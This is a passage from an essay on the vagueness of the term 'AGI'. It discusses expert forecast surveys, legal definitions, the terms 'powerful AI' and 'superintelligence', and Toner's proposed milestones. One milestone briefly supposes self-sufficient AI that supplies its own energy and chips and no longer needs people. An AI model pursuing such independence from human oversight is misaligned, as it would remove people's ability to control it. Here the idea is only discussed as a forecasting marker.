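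Toner could accept all of this and reply that the car is already in the suburbs. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how far away the speaker thinks AGI is. It works well for someone who means a machine that can learn any human job from scratch, since no current system seems close to that. But a listener who hears only "AGI" can't tell whether the speaker means this or a chatbot with good tools.

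Forecasters also need a short name for what they are forecasting. They could define it each time, but exact wording causes problems too. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Asked about the full automation of labour, they did not reach even odds until 2116. These forecasts predate the latest systems, and both dates may be too late. But the 69-year gap between them is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in thinking about the event itself, so changing the name would not remove it.

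The same need arises in policy. A government can reasonably set up an office to prepare for AGI without defining it exactly, just as a health ministry can have a department for old age without deciding when old age begins. But a pension law has to specify an age. If a law applied certain rules once a company had built AGI, every company affected would have the problem Microsoft and OpenAI had, and a strong reason to argue about the definition.

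### Whether another name would do better

"Powerful AI" avoids the suggestion that intelligence is one general thing, but it is even vaguer than "AGI", since many people would already call Astra powerful. Togelius praises Amodei for using the term because Amodei's essay details what such systems might do in particular fields, and Amodei admits which fields he knows little about. The essay's clarity comes from that detail, so an equally detailed essay about "AGI" would be just as clear. If companies start to announce that "powerful AI" has arrived, the term will need as much explanation as "AGI" does.

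Toner suggests the single word "superintelligence", meaning AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways. She recognises that this term is fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still distant enough for a fuzzy term to point towards it, as AGI was 20 years ago. This is Irving's defence applied to a more distant goal. It will fail in the same way, because a system with uneven abilities can far surpass people in most ways but not all. A machine might greatly surpass people at mathematics, law and medicine and still be unable to learn a new job, and people would disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that "superintelligence" already provokes similar disagreements. Business leaders also use the term for promotion. In the same speech in which he promised AGI soon, Son went on to promise artificial superintelligence and a "golden age".

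Toner recommends that anyone who expects AI to change society suddenly name the milestone that would cause the change. She gives four examples. Fully automated AI research might lead to AI that improves itself faster and faster. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could supply its own energy and chips, so it would no longer need people. If AI became conscious, people would have to treat it differently. These milestones could happen years apart, which a forecast about "AGI" would hide.

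Naming a specific milestone answers Togelius's charge of laziness, but some milestones are much easier to check than others. Self-sufficiency is fairly concrete, since people could look at who runs the power stations and chip factories. To check adaptability, people would again have to decide which tasks count and how quickly a system must learn them. Consciousness has no accepted test, so it would be even harder to recognise than AGI.

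Fully automated AI research looks like the most useful milestone for policy, because it concerns one industry and a definite kind of work. But observers would disagree about whether research was fully automated if AI systems wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while a few people chose the questions and allocated the computers. The companies doing the research would also have the best evidence and an interest in the answer, as OpenAI did under the AGI clause. Still, the dispute would be about who does which job in a laboratory, which an outside inspector could check.

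Precise language also has drawbacks. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who says that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people still interpret them in very different ways. Toner therefore suggests that people who expect radical change should describe vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Three years of such growth would multiply energy output by a thousand, so nobody could mistake the prediction for one about a better chatbot. Such descriptions convey how much change a forecaster expects, but they would be poor triggers for a law, because by the time anyone had measured the growth it would be too late to prepare.
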